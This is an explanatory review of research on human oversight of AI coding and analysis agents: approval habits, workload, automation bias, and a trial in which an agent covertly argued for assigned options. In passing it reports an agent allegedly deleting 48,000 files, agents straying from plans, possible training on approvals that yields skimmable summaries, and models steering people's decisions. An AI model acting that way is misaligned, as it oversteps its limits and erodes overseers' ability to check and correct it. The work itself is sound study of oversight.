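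An agent may not follow even a good plan. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers put a lot of effort into planning, working out the design with the agent, splitting large jobs into pieces they could test separately, and sometimes writing the crucial lines themselves to show what they wanted. Afterwards, several treated the plan as a record of what the agent had done. One read the plan and the final result but said, "I don't care what it does in between."

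Developers also used passing tests as a substitute for reading the code, though several acknowledged that this works only if the tests cover what matters. Some were stricter, including one who approved every line because colleagues would rely on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. Others let the agent "run wild" on prototypes that nobody would depend on.

Most of these developers never actively followed the agent's reasoning while it worked. They became suspicious when a run took unusually long, and two found that correcting an agent halfway was unreliable. One of them preferred to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers could skip live monitoring because they delegated small tasks, which finished quickly and were easy to review. This may not apply to newer agents that work for hours.

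The interviews show how some experienced users supervise agents, but not how often each method fails. Several developers felt they had little control over how the agent worked. This may reflect unclear control, but the researchers didn't compare them with developers who had clearer control. A fairly easy remedy for departures from the plan would be a program that lists every changed file that wasn't in the plan, so the developer could read those files first.

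### Letting the agent run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that more experienced Claude Code users give the agent more freedom to act without approval, but also interrupt it more often. It used logs from late 2025 and early 2026, when the default was still for users to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking permission each time, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. People with about 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

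One interpretation is that as people see the agent succeed, they gradually stop checking its actions and turn off approval requests. The rise in auto-approve fits this, as does the testers' decline over a single session. In other systems built on Anthropic's models, people also seemed less involved in complex work. Anthropic's classifier found human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, where a mistake may be harder to see. It sometimes detected involvement where there was none, so both figures may be too high.

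Anthropic prefers another interpretation, that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for problems and intervene. This explains why interruptions and the use of auto-approve rise together, and it would be a reasonable way to work. Someone who has seen many login repairs may recognise a bad one from its first few steps and not need to approve each file the AI reads. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when needed, but goes back to reviewing each action when the work affects other teams.

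The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users don't simply stop paying attention, but it is weaker evidence that they supervise well. A person who approves every action can refuse one without interrupting, so interruptions should become more common when approvals stop, even if the person is no more attentive. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. And because the two rates are averages over many sessions, most interruptions may come from sessions where people still approve actions, and people may leave the auto-approved sessions unwatched.

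People don't always interrupt Claude to stop a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In another 7%, the person had received enough help and wanted to continue alone. The logs also don't record whether someone was looking at the screen, and a harmful action that nobody noticed would produce no interruption.

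The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, too short for attention to wander far. But the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and people are most likely to leave during long runs. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. An agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer interventions, so the fall does not show that staff were watching less.

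The study neither varied nor measured how clearly people understood who was in control. To tell the two interpretations apart, researchers could plant mistakes in experienced and new users' auto-approved sessions and count how many each group stops.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that current agents undermine human supervision, or, as they put it, that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, good supervision requires attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing, and skill in the underlying work. Today's agents make attention and understanding difficult because they produce more than anyone can read and require the user to pursue a goal and guard against harm at the same time. Prolonged use then wears down the skills a person would need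 to catch mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. Companies may treat an approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired people approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, training on those approvals would lead the agent to produce more such summaries and plans, and people would scrutinise it even less. The researchers describe this feedback loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened in any system.

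The first part of the argument is well supported, including by the test with dangerous commands. The support for the claim about lasting damage is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' own accounts and on a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, a task quite different from supervising an agent. Evidence on skill loss among doctors is mixed, as the previous section described. People can also become inattentive during a long session and recover after a night's sleep, so fatigue alone does not show that a skill has decayed.

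To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. A stronger version of the objection draws on Anthropic's data. If people are bad at approving hundreds of small actions, they can leave these to an automatic check and save their attention for plans, unusual actions and finished work. The check caught far more dangerous commands than people did, and it did not get worse as sessions went on. Experienced users already seem to be moving in this direction, and they still interrupt the agent.

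This is a good reply to the view that people should approve everything, but Mitchell and colleagues do not hold that view. Their proposals include automatic checks, limits on what an agent may do without approval, and reviewing related changes as a batch. It is still disputed whether a person who no longer handles the routine actions remains able to judge the rest. The experiment by Endsley and Kiris is a reason for doubt, because people who had left the decisions to a machine understood the situation less well when the machine failed. Anthropic measured which dangerous commands got through and did not test how well people understood the work afterwards.

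Several of the paper's other proposals would help answer that question. An employer could have people record their own view before seeing the agent's, rotate them between work with and without AI, or plant known errors and give a break to anyone who starts to miss them. It could also give the final check to someone who does not benefit from a quick approval. In the web shop, the developer wants the login repair finished, so the lead developer may be a better judge of whether it is ready. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring how carefully people review is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could later use against those people. Mitchell and colleagues have not tested their proposals together.

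### What the EU AI Act asks of supervisors

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns some of these concerns into law. It covers high-risk systems, which include AI that screens job applications, as in Dell'Acqua's experiment, but would not normally include an agent repairing a web shop. The company that provides such a system must design it so that people can supervise it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

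- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules. Under that timetable, Article 14 does not yet apply.

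Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every action, which is sensible given how little people caught when approving actions in Anthropic's test. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Anthropic argues that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind barely address whether supervisors can realistically do what is expected of them at each decision.

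The ability to stop a system also has limits. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for agents that act faster than people can follow or take irreversible actions. A stop button would have been little use to the developer whose agent allegedly deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes. With an agent that fast, the developer has to restrict its file access before it starts.

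## Keeping the workload manageable

Restricting an agent's access gives the developer fewer dangers to watch for, but most of the work of using the agent remains. For the login repair, the developer still has to explain the fault, read the changes, choose between possible fixes and correct anything the agent breaks.

Whether the agent saves time depends on how long all this takes. Let H be the time needed to repair the page by hand, S the time to specify the job and R the time to review the result. Let F be the time to fix a bad result and p the probability that the result is bad. The agent saves time, on average, only if

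S + R + pF < H.

Suppose a developer takes 60 minutes to make a repair by hand. If specifying the task for an agent takes 10 minutes, reviewing the result takes 15, and one result in four needs 40 minutes of fixing, using the agent takes 35 minutes on average. In unfamiliar code, reviewing might take 35 minutes and half the results might need fixing. The average would then be 65 minutes, which is slower than working by hand.

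Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use coding agents on their own projects and had them draw diagrams of how they supervised the work. From the diagrams and observations, they identified seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching the agent, fixing code by hand (the only stage that is programming in the ordinary sense) and updating reusable instructions.

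### Thinking about one's own thinking

Much of this added work is metacognitive, meaning that people must monitor and direct their own thinking. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2023) compares the user to a manager who delegates to a team. A manager has to know what they want, divide it into tasks they can explain, judge the results and decide what to delegate.

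People can do many things without putting their intentions into words. Someone writing to a senior colleague may adopt a formal tone without thinking about it. To get the same email from an AI, they may have to notice that they want that tone and ask for it. If the result is poor, they also have to work out whether the request was unclear, the system is bad at such tasks, or they got an unlucky answer, because each calls for a different response.

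To judge the result, people need an accurate sense of their own ability. A developer who overestimates their knowledge of security may approve an insecure login page, while one who underestimates it may spend an hour rechecking a secure one.

Metacognitive demand is only part of cognitive load, the total mental effort a task requires. For example, typing a request takes more effort than speaking it but doesn't require more self-knowledge. Similarly, a shorter summary from the agent would give the developer less to read but wouldn't help them decide what counts as repaired.

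Tankelevitch and colleagues present no new data. They support their theory with other people's studies, which used much weaker systems than today's. Current models are better at guessing an unstated tone or a missing step, so writing a request has probably become easier. But judging the answer may have become harder, because an agent now returns much more work at once.

### What happens when people rate their load

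Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate the mental demand, effort, frustration and other burdens of a task. Some studies use a single rating instead. In *Beyond Productivity* (2026), Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues had 21 developers at the software company SAP keep a paper diary for four days in 2025. For each task, they noted how long it took and whether they used generative AI, and rated its mental demand from 1 to 7.

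Tasks with AI scored about 1 point higher after adjusting for task type, task length and differences between developers. For comparison, development work scored about 1.4 points higher than miscellaneous activities, such as those outside coding and meetings, and an extra hour on a task was associated with a score about 0.4 points higher.

This doesn't show that AI caused the extra load, because the developers chose when to use it and may have kept it for harder problems. The same developers tended to agree that working with AI took less mental effort overall. Both findings could be right, because if AI saves someone from several dull tasks and leaves one hard one, the day may feel easier even though the remaining task scores high for workload.

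The developers also wore wristbands that recorded heart rate, skin conductance and skin temperature. Of 11 measures, only the variation in skin temperature helped explain the ratings once the researchers accounted for what the developer was doing, and it explained little. Conklin, Gao and North (2026) report in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* that laboratory systems using eye tracking and body-worn sensors can estimate load with over 90% accuracy. But developers at work walk about, drink coffee and worry about other things, all of which can affect the body's signals.

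A higher load rating isn't always bad. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied what people do while an agent works for a minute or two. They built Sidecar, a chat panel beside the agent. The panel points out decisions the agent has made and suggests ideas to explore, but it can't change the agent's work. Sixteen people built small web tools or made videos, once with Sidecar and once without.

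Participants typically rated mental demand, a NASA-TLX item, at 5.0 out of 7 with Sidecar and 2.5 without it. But they also felt that their attention was much less fragmented with Sidecar (3.0 against 6.0), and they spent 13% of the waiting time on other browser tabs, compared with 35% without it. Six participants noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. Some of the extra effort was therefore useful thinking about the task, but some went into working out what suggestions meant and how they related to the agent's work. Participants found suggestions that looked too many steps ahead especially tiring.

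The comparison may exaggerate the difference in workload. People without Sidecar spent some of the wait answering their manager or shopping, and may not have counted that effort when they rated the task. Pu and colleagues varied the support available during the wait but not the person's authority, so the study doesn't directly test the effect of unclear control.

### Running several agents

Many developers start another agent while they wait for one to finish. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly do this, most commonly with three sessions at once. All 14 reported extra work from coordinating and monitoring the sessions. They missed questions from waiting agents and forgot what they had asked each one to do. One found that when agents' work overlapped, reconciling it took longer than doing the tasks in sequence.

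Just reading everything that AI agents write can become impossible. Long and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of about 3,200 words of output for a single user task, which takes over 13 minutes to read at an ordinary speed of 238 words a minute. Reading the output of three agents would take 40 minutes, and all three may have finished another task by then.

A rough calculation gives the number of agents one person can keep busy. Suppose each agent works alone for T minutes and then needs a minutes of attention. During one full cycle of T + a minutes, n agents need na minutes of attention, so

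na ≤ T + a, which means n ≤ T/a + 1.

If an agent works for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, a developer can manage at most five agents. If the developer also needs 3 minutes to remember what the agent was doing, each agent takes 8 minutes of attention and the limit falls to three. Even three is optimistic, because several agents can finish at once and the developer has little time left for other work.

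Long and colleagues then tested whether a better display, ParallelPilot, would help. Sixteen developers worked through two sets of six small coding tasks, once with their usual kind of tools and once with ParallelPilot added. The display showed which tasks would conflict, kept a record of each session and flagged agents that needed an answer. Ratings are out of 7.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
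|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Feeling in control of the agents | 3.9 | 4.3 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the last. People knew much better which agent needed their help, but they were not clearly better at fixing the problem. Some thought less hard about the code because they no longer had to reconstruct what each agent had done. One described this as "giving up my internal representation".

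The gain in speed may also shrink in real work, because participants did not have to review code or combine the agents' changes, which are among the most demanding parts of running agents in parallel. The study measured people's awareness of the agents but did not vary it independently, since ParallelPilot also planned the work and kept the notes. It also did not assign different numbers of agents, so it can't show how load grows with each added agent.

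*Treadstone* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that five agents need not be much harder to use than one. Its 24 participants analysed data both with five specialised agents that posted in a shared feed and with ChatGPT. They rated the agents 4.0 out of 5 for ease of use and ChatGPT 4.4, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they had to choose, though, 62.5% found ChatGPT easier.

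The agents in Treadstone worked on the same question and decided among themselves which would reply, so participants did not have to direct five separate jobs. *OrchVis* (2025) similarly proposes having one agent supervise the others, arguing that a person's effort grows at least in proportion to the number of agents they direct individually. This is a design argument, and ParallelPilot's results suggest that the person, with fewer messages to read, may know too little about the work to correct it.

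### What overloads people

The most familiar cause of overload is too many alerts. People who receive many false or unimportant warnings respond more slowly to real ones or stop responding, which researchers call alert fatigue. Conklin and colleagues cite a survey by the security company Vectra AI in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, or one every 19 seconds. The teams could not deal with 67% of them and reported that 83% were false. Vectra sells tools for detecting attacks, so its figures need some caution. But hospitals have a similar problem, with between 85% and 99.4% of clinical alarms being invalid.

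People soon learn which kinds of security alert are nearly always false. Ignoring these alerts can be sensible in the short term, because checking them rarely turns up a real attack. But a real attack may trigger an alert of a kind they have stopped reading.

Long explanations also take time to read. Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 daily users of agents, who mostly found the agents' reasoning records hard to follow. They cite a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which long reasoning records could impair people's performance. Ahmed and colleagues write that several plausible options can leave people unable to choose, and that unclear authority makes them do extra work to coordinate with the AI.

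The support for these causes varies a lot:

| Possible cause | Experiments and tests | Interviews, surveys and argument |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent alerts | Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many permission requests | Hospital alarm figures and the Vectra survey |
| Long explanations | The study by Fernandes and colleagues | Interviews by Pu and colleagues |
| Many options | Sidecar raised mental demand, but nobody varied the number of suggestions | Interviews by Pu and colleagues, argument by Ahmed and colleagues |
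| Parallel agents | ParallelPilot reduced tracking effort, but nobody varied the number of agents | Interviews by Long and colleagues |
| Unclear responsibility for checking | Tang and colleagues clarified responsibilities, but changed other things too | Argument by Ahmed and colleagues |

The evidence that unclear responsibility adds work is therefore some of the weakest, although it is easy to see how this could happen. For example, the developer and the lead developer may both run the payment tests because each thinks it is their job. Researchers could measure the extra work by adding NASA-TLX ratings to the experiment suggested earlier, in which only some developers are told who runs those tests.

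Overload can also be hard to see from outside. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for situations where agents act faster than people can review, and warns that it can go unnoticed for a long time before anything fails. Measuring how long finished work waits for review would reveal more than counting approvals, which would show an employer only that the reviewer is busy.

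### The "AI brain fry" survey

*When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 US workers. About 14% reported "brain fry", or mental fatigue from AI, and marketing had the highest rate at 26%, according to Search Engine Journal's *Marketers Report Highest Rates Of AI ‘Brain Fry,’ Report Finds*.

*'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that workers whose AI use required a lot of oversight expended 14% more mental effort and had 12% more fatigue and 19% more information overload. People who used up to three AI tools reported higher productivity, but those who used four or more reported much lower productivity.

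These are workers' own accounts. People with demanding jobs may use more tools and also be more tired, and those who are struggling may try a fourth tool because three haven't helped. The number of tools is also a poor guide to the number of agents, since one coding tool can run ten. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) defines brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's cognitive capacity. Anyone who reports it has already blamed AI for their fatigue, so their answer can't establish the cause. BCG writes only that AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion.

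The survey is useful evidence that many workers find overseeing AI tiring, and it fits the higher load that SAP's developers reported. It did not test whether unclear control was the cause, and it is a weak basis for a rule such as "use no more than three tools".

### Automation that adapts to the person

Adaptive automation is one way to prevent overload. The system takes over more of the work when the person is overloaded and gives it back when they have time. In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (2016), Aricò, Borghini and colleagues tested this with 12 student air traffic controllers in a simulator. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the controllers' brain activity, and the simulator gave them extra automated help when the recording indicated high load. The help came on mostly during the most demanding traffic, and the controllers' workload was lower than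 in sessions without it.

The experiment shows that such a system can work, at least in a simulator. But it compared adaptive help with no help. A system that helped all the time might have reduced the load just as much, so the result doesn't show that the benefit came from adapting to the person.

Few people would wear electrodes at work to have their workload measured, so Conklin and colleagues propose estimating it from the surroundings instead. Their example is a submarine technician who operates the combat control system and also watches for cyberattacks on a network of nearly a thousand devices. On the technician's screen, a sign of a serious break-in may appear beside a notice about outdated printer software.

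The system estimates the technician's load from the depth, manoeuvres and number of nearby vessels that the submarine already records. For example, it treats the load as high when the submarine is tracking more than 15 vessels. When the load is high, an AI handles more of the minor alerts itself and shows the technician only the riskiest step of a serious one. When the technician has time, the system shows more alerts and more of the reasoning behind them.

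Conklin and colleagues estimate the danger of an attack separately from workload, because the danger can rise when workload falls. During a quiet period with communications open, an attacker has a way in and the technician has time, so the system should show more alerts. When the crew is avoiding a torpedo and has no outside connection, minor alerts can wait.

This is only a design, and Conklin and colleagues describe its main assumption, that these surroundings predict how well people review alerts, as an untested hypothesis. Because a busy technician may get used to leaving everything to the AI, they would keep a record of every alert it handles and regularly make the technician review a sample. The system might still hide several alerts from a slow attack, since each alert may look minor on its own.

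A more general objection to adaptive automation is that it can cause mode confusion, because it changes who is doing what just when the person has least attention to spare. The autothrottle on flight 214 similarly changed mode while the crew was busy. Suppose the web shop's agent usually asks before changing the customer database but stops asking when the developer seems overloaded. The developer may still believe that every change is waiting for approval. When the rush ends and the agent starts asking again, the developer may not answer its first request, having got used to the agent carrying on.

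Announcing each shift would reduce the confusion, but it would also give an overloaded person another message to read. Conklin and colleagues propose a permanent display of the estimated load and the AI's current share of the work, which helps only if the technician looks at it.

The person could instead decide when to hand over more work, which is called adaptable automation. The change would then be less likely to surprise them, but they would have to notice that they were overloaded, itself a metacognitive demand. For the web shop, adapting only what the agent shows would be safer. When the developer is busy, the agent could hold back minor notes and continue with work it is already allowed to do, while changes to the customer database still wait for approval.

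## Over-reliance: how far people follow the AI

A developer with few alerts and plenty of time can still rely too much on the agent. They may accept a wrong answer, or let the agent settle a question that has no single right answer, such as how long the web shop should keep customers' data. Deleting the data after thirty days is better for privacy, but keeping it for a year makes complaints easier to handle, so somebody has to decide which matters more.

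In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) count both cases as over-reliance and distinguish this behavior from the feeling of trust. A developer may distrust the agent and still accept its change because the shop has to reopen in ten minutes.

Over-reliance is easier to study when answers can be wrong, because researchers can plant errors and see whether people accept them. For decisions with no wrong answer, researchers can make the AI favour different options with different people and see whether this changes what they decide.

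### Automation bias, from cockpits to clinics

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, in research on pilots and cockpit automation. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students did a simple simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that prompted them to respond to events. The students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and the gauges were always right. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time. Researchers call it an omission error when someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning, and a commission error when someone acts on its wrong advice.

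The students could check the aid against a gauge, but a chatbot's answer is harder to check because it can be partly right or a matter of opinion. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that chatbots state invented facts as fluently as true ones. Their examples include lawyers who filed a court document citing six cases that did not exist. The researchers also had three language models classify 1,339 reports from a database of AI incidents, and counted a report as over-reliance only if all three agreed. The number of over-reliance incidents rose as AI spread, but their share of all incidents stayed fairly steady. The rise may therefore reflect wider use of AI more than growing carelessness.

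Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested over-reliance in a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the group whose recommendations had no planted errors.

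Training in AI did not make the physicians immune to bad advice. But the 12-point gap probably overstates the harm from that advice, because both groups had the AI. A physician who ignored all three planted errors would still have had to solve those cases without help, while the other group had good advice on them. A third group without AI would have made it possible to distinguish the harm done by wrong advice from the loss of right advice. The trial varied the accuracy of the advice but kept the physicians' role the same.

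### A trial in which coin flips set the agent's opinion

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a randomised trial of the harder case, where no option is wrong. The trial tested a common assumption, described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what, each analysed data with Claude Code. They worked for a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advisory service. About 40% of the members had enrolled. The board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%, and otherwise to end it, but had not defined productivity. The participants therefore had to make four decisions about the analysis before they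 made a recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options:

| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time | Compare the farms' levels and adjust for other differences |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms | All members |
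| How to weight farms | Equally | By how much they produce |
| What to recommend | Expand the service | End it |

The choices could change the result a lot. Suppose the service led farms to buy more fertiliser, so that yield per hectare rose by 6% and costs by 5%. The rise in yield per hectare would be well above the board's threshold, but yield per unit of cost would rise by only about 1%, well below it.

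For each participant and decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without altering the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. Participants did not know that the agent had been assigned a side.

They chose the agent's option in 86% of the four analytical decisions. Chance alone would have produced 50%, because a coin flip agrees with any choice half the time. Some of the 86% must therefore be coincidence. If the agent's side determined a share f of the choices, and people agreed with it by luck in half of the rest, then

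f + (1 − f)/2 = 0.86, which gives f = 0.72.

This matches the paper's main estimate that people were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative (p < 0.001).

Many participants probably had no opinion for the agent to change. The agent stated its side first in 77% of decisions, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even when participants had already taken a side, they switched 60% of the time if the agent disagreed. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate that this is 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

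### The final recommendation

The agent's influence on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. People were 17 points more likely to recommend expanding the service when the agent favoured expansion than when it favoured closure, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The side the agent took also seemed to make people 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but this was not significant either (p = 0.110). With 50 participants, both results are compatible with no effect or with a fairly large one.

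The agent could also affect the recommendation indirectly, because someone who accepts its measure of productivity has accepted much of its conclusion. By the time participants made the recommendation, they had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with, so their earlier choices may already have determined it. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues used only the sides that the coin flips had assigned, and correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The 82% figure comes from a small sample and an analysis outside the registered plan, so it needs to be replicated.

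### What participants remembered and what they explained

Afterwards, participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated arguments that the agent had made, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. KIberblick reports that none of them suspected that somebody had assigned the agent's opinions, and that those who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the rest.

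People asked to justify a choice usually give reasons and seldom say where they first heard them, so leaving out the agent does not show that anyone was hiding its role or had forgotten it. An analyst who learned a good argument for weighting farms equally from a textbook would probably not mention the textbook. Someone the agent had persuaded would give the same answer as someone who had gone along with it, and Herdagdelen and colleagues do not claim to know which happened.

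The explanations make the work hard to check, because a manager could not tell from them how much the AI agent had decided. Turner draws the same conclusion about asking people to disclose how much they relied on AI. People's explanations had this weakness before AI, too. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents and students valued properties from listings with manipulated prices. The listed price influenced both groups equally, but the students admitted its influence, while the professionals largely insisted that they had relied on the property's features and their own judgement.

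### How much weight the trial can bear

Researchers register a plan in advance so that they can't pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result. KIberblick notes that the researchers here registered theirs after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration hardly matters for an effect of 72 points, which would appear under almost any reasonable analysis, but it is a stronger reason for caution about the smaller estimates.

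A more serious limit is that the hidden instructions made the agent argue for an assigned option. It rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other one, which an ordinary agent might do more often. Even without an assigned side, however, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. The coin flips spread its influence evenly over both options, but in ordinary use the same model could push most of its users in the same direction.

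The trial also used a single task with synthetic data, and no real farm depended on the answer, so participants had less reason to resist the AI than they would at work. They knew the methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, calls them top experts, which overstates their expertise. It also reports that 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience and that all had passed a test of causal inference, so they were qualified for the task.

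Another 11 recruits worked without AI. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), also from China, 55% of their analyses contained serious errors of method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. Their analyses also typically took longer, 90 minutes instead of 65. But the 55% represents only six people, and 新智元 reports that the 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or habits from the start. The comparison suggests that the agent prevented mistakes but can't show how many.

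### When following the agent is a mistake

If the agent did prevent errors, participants had a good reason to listen to it. Both options were defensible in every decision, so nobody chose wrongly by following the agent. Participants also could not have known that coin flips determined its opinions. The agent wrote sound code and gave honest arguments, so it was reasonable to give its opinion some weight, as people do with a competent colleague's advice.

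Following the AI is a mistake when the person had a good reason to choose otherwise and gave it up without learning anything new. An analyst might know that the cooperative's members are short of money but have plenty of land, which favours yield per unit of cost. If the agent then argues for yield per hectare because it is the standard measure, the analyst learns nothing new about the members. The 60% switching rate doesn't show how often this happened, since some participants may have switched for good reasons.

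The decision may also belong to somebody else. The cooperative's board should decide whether land or money matters more, and the analyst should at least report that the answer depends on that choice. A participant who accepted the agent's measure and wrote up one estimate could lead the board to settle the question without realizing it. A participant working without AI could make the same mistake, but an agent that presents one option well makes the other easier to overlook. KIberblick observes that a reviewer who looks only for errors will miss such a choice, because it is not an error.

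Someone may also be relying on the analyst for an independent opinion. A board has good reason for confidence if five analysts recommend expansion after separate analyses, but if all five used the same agent and accepted its usual choices, their agreement is worth little more than one analysis. Herdagdelen and colleagues are particularly concerned about research into the safety of AI itself, where experts who let an AI make their judgement calls would provide a weaker check on AI than their approval suggests.

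Unclear roles can't fully explain the 86%. Participants acted as lead analysts and submitted the final report, so they had clear formal authority over every choice. The trial varied the agent's opinion but kept that authority the same for everyone. Roles may still have been unclear at a finer level. Nobody had told participants which of the four decisions called for their own judgement, and some may have seen the choice of weights as a technical detail that the agent could fill in. Their accurate memory of the decisions is some evidence against this, because they evidently knew that choices had been made, although they may not have noticed them at the time.

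Naming the developer as the person who decides how long the web shop keeps customers' data would therefore not be enough. Even with full authority, the developer could read the agent's argument for keeping the data for a year, find it convincing and never consider the argument for 30 days.

### Handing over personal judgements

Questions without a single right answer are even more common outside work. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful forms of deference in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. They rated the conversations with automated tools so that researchers did not have to read people's private messages.

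Under one definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values. Suppose someone has to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could wrongly convince them that the land is scrub. It could pressure them into ranking jobs above wildlife when they otherwise would not. Or it could draft a public comment that doesn't express their view, which they might send anyway because they are short of time.

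Deference alone doesn't count. Children reasonably defer to parents, and adults sometimes choose to let another person lead. Losing a skill doesn't necessarily count either. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation can still get where they want to go. Applying the same test to the analysts is useful because following the agent is then a problem only if the agent gave them a false picture or led them to act against what they or the board valued.

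Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations. The risks were greater in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones. Some users had the AI write every message to a romantic partner, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before sending it, then came back for the next instruction. Others called the AI "master" or "guru" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

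These rates describe the potential for harm, since a transcript seldom shows what a person values or does afterwards. In a few conversations, users returned and expressed regret about sending messages the AI had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". There could be more such cases, because people who regret a message have no particular reason to tell the chatbot.

Among conversations on which users had given feedback, moderate or severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, because the models had changed, but the people who gave feedback, or their trust in AI, may have changed too. Users also gave a thumbs-up to these risky conversations more often than to conversations in general. Training on such ratings, like training on approvals of an agent's work, could teach a model the wrong lesson. The model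 could learn to take over decisions that users are glad to give away and later wish they had kept.

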